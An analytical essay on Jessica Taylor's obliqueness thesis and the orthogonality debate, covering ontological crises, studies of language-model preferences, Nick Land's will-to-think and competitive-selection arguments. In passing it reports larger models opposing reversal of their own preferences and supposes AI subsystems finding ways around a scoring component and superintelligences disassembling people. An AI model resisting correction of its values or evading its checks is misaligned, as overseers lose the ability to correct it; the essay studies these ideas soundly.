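Taylor promised to reconsider if someone found a satisfactory translation. Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong writer, replied that the failure to find one so far is very weak evidence that none exists. In an earlier essay, Wei Dai had suggested, and did not know how to rule out, that there might be a generic algorithm for moving from any ontology to any other, which could solve many ethical problems at once.

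Taylor answered that changes in physics have not been homomorphisms, so some warping is necessary. One could choose a measure of the warping and minimize it, but Taylor saw no reason to think any particular measure was right: "it seems more of a preference than a thing rationality applies to".

This is a fair criticism of de Blanc's method, which adds errors in predicting movement to errors in predicting observations. Rationality doesn't require anyone to weigh them equally. But if the choice of measure is a preference, designers could build that preference into the agent from the start. De Blanc has a similar idea, in which programmers would write a utility function for one ontology and software would translate it into all the others before they switched the agent on. The agent's utility function would then be complete, and the agent would only have to learn which ontology to use. The plan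 still lacks a measure that people would trust with ontologies nobody has thought of yet. Taylor's argument that reason alone does not settle the translation is therefore good, but the argument that values cannot survive it is weaker.

### The physics students

A more down-to-earth objection appeared in 2026 in the comments on *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay that endorses Taylor's view and repeats the argument from ontology. The essay adds that an agent devoted to paperclips would have to keep translating between physics and a rough human concept, which would use some of its resources. A commenter was surprised by the claim that this is hard, since people keep their goals through changes of ontology with very little trouble. For example, physics students don't usually change their taste in art or stop having sex after an introductory course on quantum mechanics.

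Another commenter replied that it depends on the change. Gaining or losing belief in an all-powerful, good God can certainly change a person's goals, and so might a discovery about personal identity. An agent will go through more such changes as it becomes more intelligent, and some will affect its goals. The essay's author instead asked whether a college course was supposed to make students orders of magnitude smarter. The objector thought this conceded the point. If students need a huge gain in intelligence before their goals change, and a new ontology isn't enough, then perhaps intelligence changes ontologies and goals separately.

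The students show that people can accept a new fundamental theory without revising their goals. They keep the ordinary concept of a painting instead of redefining it in terms of quantum states, because it still works for everything they do with paintings. But the students can't do anything that would reveal gaps in the concept. Someone who could copy a painting atom by atom would have to decide whether they had wanted the original or just an exact copy. The objection is therefore strong against the claim that every change of ontology disturbs an agent's goals, but weaker when the agent can act on what it has learned.

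### Machinery, symmetries and brains

Taylor gives three further arguments that intelligence and values are entangled. For each, one can ask whether the agent's values have changed or the agent has only learned more about what it already wanted.

One argument is that a goal takes less code to specify when it reuses concepts the mind already has. This doesn't show that learning more will make an agent drop a goal it already has or understand that goal better. A paperclip maximizer that learns calculus can represent many new goals in less code, but that gives it no reason to adopt them. The argument would bear on whether values change over time if some outside pressure favored short descriptions, such as a shortage of memory or a training process that selects for simple solutions.

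Taylor also argues that thinking leads agents to notice symmetries, where things they had treated differently are alike in the ways that matter. For example, some people think their identity depends on their particular atoms, so an exact duplicate made of different atoms would be somebody else. The counterargument is that this view distinguishes between identical configurations. Taylor observes that people who have thought more about such questions are more likely to accept arguments of this kind, and finds it hard to see their change of mind as a Bayesian update that leaves their value function unchanged.

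In the case of the atoms, though, it is natural to call the change an update. Someone who always wanted to survive, and thought that required keeping the same atoms, has corrected a mistake about survival. Only someone who wanted those particular atoms for their own sake would have to give up a value. Most people have probably never asked themselves which of these they want, so they may have no fixed value to learn about. Taylor's observation about who accepts the arguments is also weak evidence about the effects of thinking, because people who spend years on such puzzles may have been unusual to begin with, and they often learn from each other.

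The last argument is that human brains are too messy to divide into values and beliefs. Even a part that seems to hold values may resemble the function learned in deep Q-learning, where a neural network estimates how much future reward each action will bring. If a lever stops delivering food, the network's estimate for pulling it will fall, even though the reward for food hasn't changed. The estimates look like values but contain a good deal of factual knowledge. However, Q-learning keeps the reward separate from the estimates, so the comparison shows that a value part may be hard to find by looking at the learned network, but not that there isn't one.

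Taylor's point about language is harder to answer. People develop values partly by talking and reasoning, and Taylor mentions the philosopher Peter Singer as a case in which moral reflection changed what people say they value and how they act. Someone who gives up meat after reading Singer may have always opposed needless suffering and only now applied this to animals, or may have begun to care about animals for the first time. Their diet would be the same either way, and their own explanation of it might be too. The argument from brains is the best of the three for the claim that agents don't factorize, but Taylor grants that it is about people and doesn't rule out orthogonality for superintelligences.

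### The preferences of language models

Since Taylor's post, several groups have measured whether large language models' preferences become more coherent or more alike as the models become more capable. Their results are relevant to the obliqueness thesis, though the groups were not testing it.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and made them choose one from each pair. They then looked for a set of utilities that would predict each model's choices. Utilities predicted the choices of larger models better. In the largest models, the chance that three outcomes formed a cycle a money pump could exploit, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, fell below 1 percent. More capable models also had utilities more similar to one another's, and larger models were more opposed to futures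 in which their own preferences had reversed.

This seems to support both Taylor's claim that intelligence brings coherence and the diagonal idea that it brings agreement, but critics mostly question whether the choices reveal values at all. Mazeika and colleagues had reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked the same model to compare lives in 11 countries on a scale with a neutral option, and it chose "No preference" every time. When they removed the neutral option, its choices produced a ranking of countries.

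Language models' preferences also vary with the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models choose among 50 outcomes, either with no stated task or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The overall ranking barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. But on average 60.8 percent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings, and for the typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other varied by a factor of 2.47. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, was the most sensitive to the setting, and the smallest model was the least. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but this result runs against the idea that more capable models have more stable preferences.

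Even a coherent ranking of outcomes may have little influence on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to some of seven models' choices, and these predicted 94.4 percent of the rest. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Judges who did not know about the promise preferred entries written for highly ranked outcomes 51.2 percent of the time, no better than chance. Urging the models to try hard produced the better entry 76.8 percent of the time. The method of eliciting preferences also matters. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) reports that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty describe their actions substantially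 better than the preferences they state.

Models can also be incoherent when they judge on someone else's behalf. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models how much a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels, and what price change would make the person indifferent between two of them. No single utility function fitted both sets of answers. These answers are predictions about a customer, so a model could predict badly and still have consistent preferences of its own.

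The growing similarity between models is the result closest to diagonality, and it also appears outside preferences. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, compared the passages that models highlight in web documents. On their scale, agreement was about 0.04 between human readers, 0.056 between two models from 2024, and 0.178 between two models from 2026. The models' agreement with readers also rose, but it stopped at the level of agreement between readers.

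Diagonality, however, would have to hold even for minds that start with different values. Language models learn from much of the same text, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is why the models' utilities converge. If larger models simply absorb the values in that text more accurately, they will become more alike without reflecting on those values. The studies also compare different models, whereas Taylor's thesis is partly about what happens to one agent as it learns. A better test would train two families of models on texts with opposing values and check whether the larger models disagreed less than the smaller ones. Another would give a single model much more time to think about its preferences, with no new data, and compare its choices before and after.

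## Does the argument succeed, and what would it mean for AI alignment?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. If Taylor is right, a superintelligence's values will change as it learns, but its final values will still depend partly on its initial ones. In a comment on Taylor's post, Wei Dai asked why this should make alignment any less important. As long as superintelligences can end up with different values, and people hold or ought to hold only some of those values, it matters which kind people build. Dai thought this put Taylor much closer in practice to Yudkowsky than to Land, whose view implies that people should simply make AI more capable.

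Dai also doubted that the idea of value change was new to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) proposes that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had longer to reflect, to the extent that their wishes would then agree. An AI built this way would not permanently fix the values people have now.

### Influence through a translation

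Taylor replied that alignment is less important than orthogonality suggests, because people have less influence over the outcome. Their influence also has to be translated into the superintelligence's concepts, which changes it. Taylor objected that CEV treats humanity's extrapolated wishes as a definite object, though nobody has defined them mathematically. Even if someone did, an AI would be unsure what the definition implied. If the AI handled this uncertainty as a logical inductor does, its conclusions could depend on probabilities that no amount of thinking would correct.

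This is a good objection to CEV as an exact target, but it doesn't show that all targets are equally good. Two different extrapolations of human wishes might both lead to futures far better, by human standards, than a universe of paperclips.

Dai then asked whether Taylor meant that people's present values are their real ones, and that they may have to choose between keeping those values and having superintelligence. Taylor said this was close, and that aligning a superintelligence with existing human values is probably impossible. But Taylor thought people can still have preferences about modest increases in intelligence, such as whether neural networks help them think better. Taylor suggested focusing on these and trying to reduce value drift at each step, without expecting today's preferences to extend through many changes of ontology. Taylor compared this to carrying out CEV in reality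 rather than as a thought experiment.

These comments go well beyond the post, where Taylor writes only of "complications" for theories that assume people have values for an AI to share. Taylor compares influencing the far future to steering a boat in a current, which the sailor can neither ignore nor simply follow, and recommends forecasting what superintelligence would be like if nobody intervened before looking for ways to change the outcome. Nothing there makes alignment impossible, and to reach that conclusion Taylor needs the further premise that values altered by learning no longer count as the original ones. But someone who gives up meat after reading Peter Singer still has recognizably human values, and many people would be content with an AI whose values changed no more than that.

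Taylor's guess that values are nearly diagonal better supports the low priority. Taylor argued in the review of Land that a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer would agree about most things for millions of years. Both would turn much of the Earth into computing hardware, harvest the Sun's energy faster and send self-replicating probes across the galaxy. They would disagree only much later, about what to build with the resources they had gathered.

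But people are on the Earth when this starts. In the comments on the review, Taylor said that a friendly AI might still take human bodies apart, but would scan people into a simulation and enhance them. A paperclip maximizer would not have a friendly AI's reason to preserve them. The two AIs could therefore do almost all the same things and still differ, within the first few years, in whether anyone survived.

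Taylor also told Dai about several practical disagreements with Yudkowsky. Taylor did not consider aligning superintelligence with human values a priority, and was not calling for a global AI shutdown to give more time to a project that Taylor thought was confused. Taylor opposed more AI regulation "on the margin", but admitted to having no full argument for this and called it a political matter. Taylor's stated reasons for leaving MIRI included its security policies, the belief that advanced AI was further off, and that discussing abstract research ideas seemed more important.

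None of these positions follows from obliqueness. Taylor left MIRI seven years before publishing the thesis. Someone who accepts it could just as well favor strict regulation, since an AI whose values change unpredictably is a reason to be careful.

### Who should control the future?

Because so many philosophical questions are open, Dai wanted some legitimate and trustworthy group to "grab hold of the whole future", so that humanity could still choose well once it knew more. Dai ruled out holding that much power personally, and was willing to consider other ways of keeping options open, such as a pause in AI development. Dai argued that Taylor could dismiss this concern only by confidently rejecting several philosophical positions, and didn't see how anyone could do that.

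Taylor answered that people have tried to control the future before, with mixed results, and that such attempts have a mostly bad reputation. Some communists, for instance, might have believed that capitalism would eventually destroy everything people value, and concluded that global communism was the cautious choice. Taylor also saw a risk of "Pascal's mugging", in which the size of a possible benefit persuades someone to act on a very small probability. People may become attached to theories in which their own choices are almost infinitely important, and think too little about whether the theories are true.

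A commenter thought the record was better than that, because industrialists and others who tried to keep humanity in control of its future, without putting themselves in charge, had mostly done good. The commenter blamed the disasters on people who sought power for themselves and their friends. Taylor replied that industrialism aimed at only part of the future, on a human timescale. Taylor added that communism was meant to put workers in charge, not the revolutionaries' friends, and was not convinced that a global version would have turned out well.

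Taylor's examples are a fair warning about seizing control, but they are a weaker argument against a pause, which could leave the big decisions to later generations. A pause is also dangerous, since enforcing one worldwide might take a lot of power. Taylor didn't rule out that taking control of the future could be right at some point, but denied that this possibility was reason enough to support current plans. By then Taylor and Dai were arguing about how to act under uncertainty, and Dai's case would be much the same whether orthogonality or obliqueness were true.

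### Designing a mind and growing one

A different objection is that Taylor has misjudged what strong orthogonality is about. Commenters raised it in 2026 in response to *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay by a writer who uses the name lumpenspace. The essay distinguishes logical orthogonality, the claim that a brilliant paperclip maximizer exists somewhere among all possible minds, from empirical orthogonality, the claim that realistic training and competition could plausibly produce one. Lumpenspace rejects the empirical claim.

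A commenter replied that the weak and strong forms of the orthogonality thesis both concern someone who understands intelligence deeply and designs a mind from scratch, without rivals. Neither form covers minds that people grow through training or find through a competitive search, where some goals are obviously more likely than others. The commenter was also unsure whether the strong form is true. One hard case was an agent that must cover the universe in paperclips while believing that 4 is prime. That goal is short to state, but the false belief seems to make the agent harder to design than the goal's length would suggest.

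This objection also affects Taylor's statistical reading. Taylor treats strong orthogonality as a claim about the length of the shortest program for an agent, which is a claim about design, but then uses it to forecast which agents are likely. Shortening a program can make an agent far more likely to arise by chance while barely making it easier to design. For example, reusing 400 bits of a mind's own concepts makes an agent 2^400 times as likely to be produced by random coin flips, but saves a designer only about 50 typed characters. Yudkowsky's strong form is about difficulty, so Taylor could be right about which agents are likely without refuting it.

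The objection does not refute Taylor's arguments about daemons and ontology, because both problems could arise in a carefully designed mind. They would then count against the strong form of the orthogonality thesis even on Yudkowsky's terms. The objection is more damaging to the arguments about messy brains and value-relevant symmetries, which are mainly about people.

People do use orthogonality as a forecast, though. In the 2026 discussion, Taylor said that when someone suggests an AI would adopt a complex and interesting goal, others often reply by citing the orthogonality thesis, although the weak form does not justify that reply. In reply to critics, lumpenspace quoted an Effective Altruism Forum post whose author had run a poll on what the thesis implies. In that poll, 14 of the 16 respondents chose the option that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one.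 The sample is small, but the thesis is easy to misunderstand in this way. Another commenter suggested leaving the thesis alone and attacking the forecast under a separate name, such as "empirical orthogonality", which would have avoided much of the argument.

Critics also complained that value change under a new ontology was already the standard view, since LessWrong writers had discussed ontological crises for years. They are partly right, as de Blanc's paper on the problem dates from 2011. But de Blanc assumes that the old goal has enough content to carry over, and looks for the best way to do it. Taylor adds something new, whether or not it belongs under the heading of orthogonality, by doubting that there is a best way and that agents usually have a separate goal to carry over.

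### Gandhi's pill

Land agrees that intelligence changes values, but he thinks it changes them in a particular direction. He starts from goals such as staying alive, gathering resources and becoming smarter, which the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued would be useful to almost any agent. Most writers on AI safety treat these as means to other ends. Land claims that they are the only real purposes, because nature has only ever produced final values by exaggerating useful means. For example, an animal that explores to find food might have descendants that explore for the sake of exploring. On this view, minds come to want intelligence itself as they grow more intelligent, a drive Land calls the will-to-think.

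Taylor thinks Land's best argument is his reworking of a thought experiment about Gandhi. In the familiar version, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed. This illustrates why an agent would protect its present goals. Land's pill would instead make Gandhi much more intelligent, but it might also change his values in ways he can't foresee, and he could think the change through only after taking the pill. Land asks whether we trust anything above intelligence as a guide to doing the right thing. He thinks any answer other than "no" is self-defeating, so Gandhi should take the pill. Taylor was inclined to agree.

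Dai objected that Gandhi has more than two choices. Gandhi could look for other ways to become smarter and pick the one least likely to subvert his values. He could also study metaethics first, to better understand what preserving his values would mean, or work out which methods of thinking lead to sound philosophical conclusions. Taylor conceded that Land was overconfident and the pill unrealistic, but thought the lesson still held, because thinking hard about metaethics will in practice change a person's values. Dai was not sure of that. Some people study metaethics, conclude that there are no moral facts and decide to keep the values they have. Dai considered them overconfident too, but they show that nobody yet knows whether correct thinking would change a person's values.

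Even if Taylor is right that such thinking changes values, it need not change them in Land's direction. Another commenter offered as evidence that it does the fact that curiosity and the desire for complexity increase with intelligence, from thermostats through mosquitoes, rats and chimpanzees to people. But rats got their greater curiosity from evolution, which also shaped their brains, and not from reasoning. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how thinking would change a single agent's values.

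It's also unclear whether pursuing more intelligence would lead every mind in the same direction. A commenter on lumpenspace's essay pointed out that there are endless ways to become more intelligent, just as mathematics can always be extended in more directions. Two minds that wanted only intelligence could still develop very differently, which would look more like obliqueness than diagonality.

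### A tax on paperclips

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* turns Land's claim into an argument about competition. It credits Taylor with showing that beliefs and values don't separate cleanly. Among agents that improve themselves and compete, lumpenspace argues, those whose goals naturally lead them to seek intelligence and keep their options open will do better. A paperclip maximizer has to translate its goal into each new theory of physics, resist changes that would make its motives more adaptive, and defend itself against rivals without these burdens.

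The obvious reply is that a paperclip maximizer can also pursue intelligence, as a means to making paperclips. In the essay, lumpenspace accepts this but argues that competition also tests whether an agent's motives hold up as it learns. How much this matters depends on how much the paperclip goal disadvantages an agent, which lumpenspace does not estimate.

How far a paperclip maximizer falls behind depends heavily on how much of its growth translation uses up, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose two agents start out equal. One is devoted to intelligence and grows by 10 percent a year, while the other is devoted to paperclips and grows by 9.9 percent because translation uses up a hundredth of its growth. After 1,000 years, the first is about 2.5 times as large. The competition cannot last much longer, because anything that grew by 10 percent a year from a single atom would need all the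 atoms in the observable universe, roughly 10^80, in under 2,000 years. By then the first agent would be about six times as large. If translation used up a fifth of the growth instead, it would be more than a quadrillion times as large. A paperclip maximizer could also lose less growth by putting off most of the translation until the competition was over.

According to lumpenspace, the strongest objection is that one agent might win early and face no more competition. In reply, lumpenspace argues that the winner would still have to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it could not fully predict, and that intelligence helps with all of these. The British Empire was inventive at its height and still fell apart, and its parts kept competing. But empires consist of people with their own goals. An AI that could copy itself exactly, and check the copies, might not break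 up in the same way. The essay lists a stable victory by an agent with a narrow goal among the outcomes that would count against its view.

It also suggests that an agent clever enough to defeat everyone would notice that its goal was an accident of training. A commenter expected the agent to notice this but not care. People know that their values came from evolution, and they still care about those values.

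### Locusts

Competition might not favor intelligence at all. A commenter argued that thinking uses energy, so selection works against agents that are smarter than they need to be. This could help explain why evolution took so long to produce humans. Greater intelligence has sometimes brought in more energy than it used by opening up new sources, but if the supply is fixed, or there is nothing left to discover, simpler agents may win. The commenter imagined "locusts", probes just intelligent enough to copy themselves across space and consume whatever energy they find. Another commenter made a similar argument, pointing to ants, which are very successful without being clever, and suggested that small programs able to copy themselves with few resources and adopt one another's methods might do even better.

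One reply was that intelligence also helps a species gain energy, and that the most intelligent species on Earth now controls most of the available energy. Another was that a war in space would reward good strategy as well as large numbers of probes, so the winning side would probably use several kinds of mind, some of them very intelligent. On the example of ants, lumpenspace replied that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

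These replies make it plausible that some intelligence helps in competition, but Land's argument requires more than that. If the winners stop getting smarter once extra thinking uses more resources than it gains, then they use intelligence as a tool, as a paperclip maximizer would. The locusts are just as much a problem for anyone who hopes that whatever wins will be worth admiring.

### Taylor's part in the 2026 debate

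Taylor joined this discussion, confirmed that lumpenspace understood the obliqueness thesis, and said that lumpenspace had prompted the reading of Land that led to the post. The two agreed that intelligent agents tend to have different goals from unintelligent ones, so it makes sense to call some goals smarter than others. This is the basic idea of obliqueness, and agreeing with it doesn't commit Taylor to the further claim that all minds converge on intelligence.

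Taylor explained to a skeptical commenter that, for Land, a system can remain intelligent only if no other drive can overrule its drive to think. Taylor noted that the main way around this would be for a paperclip maximizer to keep choosing to become smarter until near the end of the universe, and only then turn to paperclips.

Taylor also described a possibility between Land's view and MIRI's. An AI might have one part that scores possible futures by a simple rule, while its other parts grow smarter, develop drives of their own and find ways around the scoring part. Taylor said a MIRI researcher could accept this account of early AIs and still expect a later, smarter version to settle on a final goal. If so, the AI's values would be oblique until it settled on that goal and fixed afterwards, and people's influence would depend on what happened before then.

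The skeptic also asked whether it matters if a superintelligence has humane goals. Taylor found the question unclear and instead described some personal choices, such as writing philosophy about AI and not generally supporting regulation. Taylor felt that "intelligence is good" was closer to the truth than "human intelligence is good", but distinguished what is good from what Taylor wants. For example, Taylor could imagine not wanting an AI that tortured people to become smarter. Taylor also doubted that anyone can predict what people would value after much more thought, but guessed that people probably would not agree to rule out killing sentient beings.

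The skeptic was fairly sure that rapid self-improvement by an AI like today's would lead to an outcome the skeptic would like far less than one where people made themselves smarter instead. That worry would remain even if Land is right about convergence. Even lumpenspace warns that a superintelligence devoted to intelligence might be indifferent to whether people survive, and if every superintelligence ended up that way, choosing an AI's first goal carefully would not help.
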